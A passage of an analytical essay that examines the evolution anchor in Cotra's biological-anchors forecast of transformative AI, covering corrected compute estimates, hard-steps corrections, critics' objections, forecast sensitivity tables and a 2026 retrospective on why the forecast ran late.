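The original post gives 10^70. It also gives the number of atoms as 10^40, although its own factors multiply to 10^44, and neither number leads to 10^70. Ahuja and Schmidt attribute the 70 to a typing error and use 10^60. The mistake extends to the post's claim that its result is 10^30 times larger than Cotra's, when the correct ratio is 10^19.

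Even the corrected figure is hardly an estimate. The factor of 10^6 has no derivation, and it makes the simulated world far too small. The atmosphere alone contains roughly 10^44 atoms, and the oceans contain about a thousand times as many. One operation per atom per second is also much too low, as the blogger admits, because every atom responds to the atoms around it. Simulations of molecules usually advance in steps of about a millionth of a billionth of a second, which alone would add fifteen orders of magnitude. Other considerations would lower the figure. It starts from people, who have existed for only a sliver of the period, and most of the atoms in a body could be somewhere else without affecting how intelligent its descendants become.

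Sempere assumed for the sake of argument that the simulation needs molecular detail, but acknowledged that cellular detail might be enough. Ahuja and Schmidt doubted that a rerun of evolution would need such fine detail. Nobody has given a reason to think that natural selection would stop producing intelligent animals if the simulation treated water as a smooth fluid.

### Computation outside the neurons

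The argument about DNA still holds despite the bad arithmetic, and it fits with the reader's objection about the immune system. Cells were finding food and repairing themselves long before nervous systems existed. If all this counts as part of evolution's computation, it is arbitrary to count only what nervous systems compute.

There are about 10^30 single-celled organisms on Earth. If each counted for one operation per second, they would perform 10^30 FLOP/s, a hundred thousand times as much as Cotra's neurons, and the anchor would rise to 10^46 FLOP. This rate is invented, but it is very low for a cell, and it raises the anchor more than Erdil's energy budget does.

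Someone designing a rerun of evolution could leave much of this out. Animals in a world without parasites don't need immune systems, and a simulated animal's energy can be a single number that goes up when it eats. But the designer can't easily know which of the missing parts helped to make animals intelligent. Parasites and predators kept changing what animals had to do to survive, and a world without them might take little computation to simulate because little would evolve in it.

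Among the estimates with a stated total, only the two that count the computation for detail worm by worm or atom by atom move the anchor by more than Cotra's standard deviation of five orders of magnitude. The energy and atom estimates replace her total, and the others add to it.

| What the estimate counts | Source | Total FLOP | Shift in OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight, at the efficiency of a human body | Ahuja and Schmidt | 2 × 10^40 | −0.7 |
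| Sunlight, at the efficiency of a human brain | Ahuja and Schmidt | 6 × 10^40 | −0.2 |
| Neurons and one Minecraft computer | Ahuja and Schmidt | 10^41 | 0 |
| Neurons and one atmosphere simulation | Ahuja and Schmidt | 10^41 | 0 |
| Neurons and a graphics card per ten-metre square | Reader of Sempere's post | 1.4 × 10^41 | +0.15 |
| Neurons and a graphics card per human-sized creature | Reader of Sempere's post | 1.5 × 10^41 | +0.2 |
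| Sunlight, with Erdil's deductions | Erdil, as reported by Ahuja and Schmidt | 10^45 | +4 |
| Neurons and a graphics card per worm | Reader of Sempere's post | 10^48 | +7 |
| Atoms, at one operation a second each | Meandering Moose, corrected | 10^60 | +19 |

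## Whether the anchor is still an upper bound, and what changes in the forecasts

Cotra gave the evolution anchor only 10% of the weight in her forecast, but others used it to persuade sceptics. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, summarised her report for general readers in *Forecasting transformative AI: the “biological anchors” method in a nutshell* (2021). He called the evolution estimate very conservative because machine learning can make progress much faster than the trial and error of natural selection. Some people think human brains reason in ways that present-day AI can never match. Karnofsky replied that a rerun of natural selection should rediscover whatever is unique about brains, and that even this estimate gave about a 50% chance of TAI by 2100.

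Sempere found the same argument forceful. He wasn't sure how many others treated the anchor as an upper bound, though he remembered a couple of cases. A reader of an earlier version of his post told him he was understating how much people relied on it.

Another reader explained how to use the bound in a forecast. The anchor is 18 orders of magnitude above the roughly 10^23 FLOP used to train GPT-3. Someone who thinks a computation as large as the anchor would be 90% likely to work should put 90% of their probability on requirements at or below the anchor, but most of that 90% can still lie far below it.

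For 10^41 FLOP to be an upper bound, it has to cover all the computation in the rerun of evolution, and Sempere disputes that it does. The rerun also has to have a good chance of producing intelligence, and whoever sets it up has to know what the simulated genomes should be able to build. Other critics questioned whether these last two conditions hold.

### How lucky evolution was

People can only ask how intelligence evolved on a planet where it did. Evolution may have run on many planets and produced general intelligence on very few, in which case a single rerun with the computation evolution used on Earth would probably fail. Erdil raised this problem in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*. He thought that, at worst, one would have to divide the bound by the probability that a single run succeeds, and nobody knows that probability.

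He turned to a model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which evolution has to pass through several "hard steps". A step is hard if the expected wait for it is much longer than a planet stays habitable. With N hard steps, the chance of completing all of them within time T is roughly proportional to T^N, as long as T is short compared with the waits. Doubling the time therefore multiplies the chance by about 2^N, which makes one long run much more useful than many short ones.

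Erdil took from Hanson's work a rough chance of 10^-20 that a given planet produces a spacefaring civilisation within ten billion years. If that requires N hard steps, the run has to last 10^(20/N) times as long to bring the chance close to even, which raises the anchor by about 20/N orders of magnitude. Hanson's estimate of ten hard steps gives a correction of only two orders of magnitude, but two steps would give ten and a single step would give twenty.

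Ahuja and Schmidt list the correction as "up to 6 OOM" (orders of magnitude), which would put the anchor between 10^41 and 10^47 FLOP. By Erdil's formula, a correction of six OOM corresponds to slightly more than three hard steps, so the correction could be larger if there were fewer steps.

The model also gives a way to estimate N. On planets where every step happens in time, the steps are on average equally far apart, and the time left before the planet becomes uninhabitable is about as long as the gap between steps. If life on Earth took four billion years to produce humans and has another billion left, that suggests about four hard steps and a correction of five orders of magnitude. A change that took only a few million years, such as the one from apes to humans, was probably not a hard step. Erdil thought this might remove the problem if most of what matters for general intelligence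 happened during the change from apes to humans, but he was unsure.

Another reason to expect a smaller correction is that Hanson's model covers the whole history of life, whereas Cotra's anchor starts with the first neurons, about 600 million years ago. The origin of life and the first complex cells may have been hard steps, but a rerun of evolution that begins with a simple nerve net doesn't have to repeat them. If hard steps are about a billion years apart, the period since the first neurons probably contains one or none.

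The anchor needs a correction for luck only if the evolutionary period it covers included a highly improbable step. The size of the correction depends on how improbable that step was, which we can't determine from the fossil record. In Hanson's model, on the planets where intelligence evolves in time, a step with an expected wait of a trillion years takes about as long as one with an expected wait of a hundred billion.

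Some scientists doubt that there were any hard steps. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, argue that humans may have been a probable outcome of evolution. In their alternative model, the delays occurred because certain kinds of life had to wait until Earth's surface could support them. That would remove the correction for luck but make the environment more important, because a rerun of evolution would have to provide the right conditions at each stage. Anyone who uses this model to defend the anchor therefore has more reason to worry about Sempere's objection.

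### What the simulated genomes could build

Natural selection changed brains indirectly, through the genomes that build them as an animal grows. Anyone rerunning evolution has to decide what a simulated genome can encode and what kinds of brain it can produce. Cotra starts from a primitive nerve net but doesn't specify what it can turn into.

Jennifer Lin made this objection in *A review of the Bio Anchors report* (April 2022), which won a prize in a contest for criticism of effective altruism. According to the judges' summary, nobody knows how to specify a range of architectures that contains one capable of general intelligence and that a computer could search efficiently. They added that the evolution anchor may not work as a bound without such a range.

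If the range of architectures leaves out the one that matters, no amount of computation will find it. Adding orders of magnitude therefore can't correct this problem, as it could if the estimate had only left out some computation. Ahuja and Schmidt list the effect as upward but unquantified for this reason.

A commenter on Lin's post disagreed with her but wasn't sure how to argue the point. The commenter imagined a "special sauce" in the brain that programmers might exclude by accident, or might include in a range so large that even a search using 10^44 FLOP wouldn't find it. Lin seemed to think this was about 50% likely and Cotra about 10%, while the commenter thought even 5% was generous, given the history of AI and what is known about the brain. By the commenter's own account, they disagreed because they had different intuitions.

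Astral Codex Ten found in 2026 that the scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used in training it, had mostly held since Cotra's report, without the paradigm shift some critics had expected. This is some evidence against the view that existing methods lacked an essential ingredient. The progress since the report doesn't help anyone design a simulated genome, because developers made it without one.

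### What a higher anchor does to the forecast

According to Karnofsky, Cotra's report gives TAI a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. Since the evolution anchor has a weight of 10%, changing it can't move any of these figures by more than 10 percentage points. The most pessimistic change would move the whole 10% to the case in which no anchor is enough and TAI doesn't arrive this century.

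The effect on the 2100 figure is smaller still. The evolution anchor has a 10% weight and alone gives only a 50% chance by 2100, so it contributes 5 percentage points to the total. If it contributed nothing, the chance would fall from 80% to 75%. It contributes less by 2055, so the median date would hardly change.

The effect is much larger for someone who relies on the anchor alone. To estimate it, we can treat Cotra's range as a bell curve with a standard deviation of five OOMs. If the chance by 2100 is 50%, a project in that year can buy the median amount of compute. Raising the anchor by six OOMs leaves that project 1.2 standard deviations short, and the chance falls to about 12%.

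| Rise in the anchor | Chance of TAI by 2100, evolution anchor alone | Chance of TAI by 2100, all anchors weighted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 80% |
| 1 OOM | 42% | 79% |
| 3 OOMs | 27% | 78% |
| 6 OOMs | 12% | 76% |
| 10 OOMs | 2% | 75% |

(Cotra's actual range is a little wider than this and has a longer tail towards smaller amounts, so her own model would show a gentler decline.)

The middle column applies to the sceptics Karnofsky had in mind. For them, an error of six OOMs lowers even odds to about one in eight. If the environment only doubled the total, the anchor would rise by 0.3 OOMs and the same odds would fall by two or three percentage points.

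Discarding the anchor could even make the forecast more optimistic. If its 10% weight were divided among all the other possibilities in proportion to their weights, the chance of TAI by 2100 would rise to about 83%. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, the AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn proposed cutting the anchor's weight to 3% because evolutionary algorithms are inefficient, which implies that people could find something better.

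Lin's objection could change the forecast much more than the missing computation would, because it applies to the probability that none of the anchors is enough. If that probability rose from Cotra's 10% to the 25% she considered defensible, and the other weights shrank in proportion, the chance of TAI by 2100 would be about 67%. If it rose to the 50% that the commenter attributed to Lin, the chance would be about 44%.

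### What Sempere recommended

Sempere thought readers should slightly widen their forecasts towards later dates and become slightly less confident in Karnofsky's *The Most Important Century*, a series of essays that relies heavily on advanced AI arriving this century. He also thought they should view projects like the Patient Philanthropy Project slightly more favourably. That project plans to give its money away much later and more or less assumes that advanced AI won't arrive soon.

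Sempere put these changes at between 0.1% and 10%. The low figure was for someone who keeps careful track of their forecast and doesn't much care about the evolution anchor. The high figure was for someone who replaces the anchor's entire weight with much later dates and greatly prefers Cotra's forecast to those of Joseph Carlsmith and Tom Davidson, who also worked at Open Philanthropy. People who relied mainly on the anchor might need a much larger change. These figures fit the table reasonably well, though Sempere didn't say whether he meant percentage points.

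He also suggested asking whether people find arguments for early dates more often than arguments for late ones, and how closely anyone had checked Open Philanthropy's reports. He gave no figure for how much the answers should change the forecasts. A reader who concludes that such reports get too little scrutiny has a reason to trust all of their estimates less, not only the evolution anchor.

One reader questioned the recommendation about philanthropy. Expecting advanced AI to arrive later doesn't by itself mean that donors should save their money, because they may find opportunities now that do more for the distant future than a larger donation later would. Sempere accepted the point.

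### The dispute over whether it matters

The reader who had allotted a graphics card to every ten-metre square thought that none of this affected forecasts much. Cotra and the others this reader knew used the anchor as a loose upper bound and put little probability near it, so the reader thought raising it by six orders of magnitude would barely change their results. The reader called anyone whose forecast did depend on it "silly" and said they should stop relying on it.

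Sempere replied that he wasn't trying to refute people who worried about AI. He said the anchor had given even sceptics a strong reason to assign a substantial probability to catastrophe this century. If it was weaker than they had thought, work on the long-term future that had nothing to do with catastrophe became slightly more valuable.

Another commenter, Rohin, objected to how the discussion had gone. Sempere had said the bound might be too low, and the reader had answered with a way to simulate the environment with little compute. When others found problems with that answer, the reader said the anchor didn't matter anyway. Rohin agreed that it didn't matter much, and gave it very little weight in his own forecast. But he thought someone who switches questions should say so, and should first admit any change of mind about the original question.

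Cotra expects better algorithms to reduce the computation needed for training, at a rate she based on evidence from machine learning. Rohin also objected that the computation needed to simulate a world might not fall at the same rate. The reader pointed out that her spreadsheet has a separate setting for algorithmic progress under each anchor. Rohin replied that being able to change a number doesn't make the original number right. If someone predicts advanced AI in a thousand years and a critic argues for ten, pointing out that the spreadsheet accepts ten doesn't defend the original prediction.

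The reader eventually conceded much of this. They had not realised that some people put a lot of probability on the evolution anchor itself. For those people, a couple of orders of magnitude would matter, and the graphics-card estimate would need much closer scrutiny and might be inadequate. The reader still felt that Rohin's account was partly unfair, but accepted the advice and stopped arguing.

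That concession seems right to me insofar as it separates whether the bound is sound from how much it matters, since the two questions need different evidence. Showing that the anchor has little weight in Cotra's forecast does not establish that 10^41 FLOP would be enough to rerun evolution.

### Training runs since 2020

Cotra compared AlphaStar with less than a second of evolution, and newer models can be compared the same way. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the computation available for training grows by a factor of 3.6 a year. Starting from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP in 2020, that growth gives about 2 × 10^26 FLOP for a leading training run in 2026. At 10^25 FLOP/s, the world's nervous systems perform that much computation in about 22 seconds. Even if this estimate for the training run is a thousand times too low, the run corresponds to only about six hours of evolution.

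As of late 2026, AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. These models could not exist if training had to be about as inefficient as natural selection.

A commenter on Erdil's post had already made the similar argument that a theory based on the computation in evolutionary history fails to explain the success of deep learning and so deserves no further consideration. Erdil answered that the figure was an upper bound, not a central estimate. He also didn't think that training computation growing by six or seven orders of magnitude in a decade was strong evidence that advanced AI would need much less than 10^40 FLOP.

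The models of 2026 strengthen the commenter's case against the anchor as a guess about how much compute training requires, but don't settle it. No AI has yet made the world economy grow ten times faster, as Cotra's definition of TAI requires. The models also learned from human writing, which a rerun of evolution would not have. Their success is no evidence that a rerun would fit within 10^41 FLOP, because nobody trained them by simulating evolution.

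### Why the forecast was too late

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, reviewed Cotra's forecast in March 2026 and concluded that the anchors were not the main problem. He relied on John Crox's 2025 assessment of a later model that Davidson had built on Cotra's. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective computation to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. Effective computation counts the amount of computation and how efficiently algorithms use it. With the corrected rates, Davidson's model gives 2030 for human-level AI.

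The main source of the error was Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress, which she had based mostly on a paper about image recognition. That was an easy task on which researchers had already made most of the simple improvements, and progress on harder tasks turned out to be much faster. She had warned that she had spent less time on this estimate than on any other main part of the model.

By contrast, Alexander found that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor, which he considered the most plausible, hardly changed the result, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancelled out. He misstated the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, but this doesn't affect his conclusion. By 2022, Cotra had moved her median from 2050 to 2040, and Alexander guessed that she had since moved it even earlier.

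Faster growth also makes an error in the anchor matter less. If effective computation grows 10.7 times a year, or about one OOM, an anchor six OOMs too low would delay an affordable rerun by about six years. At the rate Cotra expected, the delay would be about eleven years. But if Rohin is right that better learning algorithms don't reduce the computation needed to simulate worlds, only growth in raw computation helps with the environment. Raw computation has grown 3.6 times a year, so the delay would again be about eleven years even if that growth continues.
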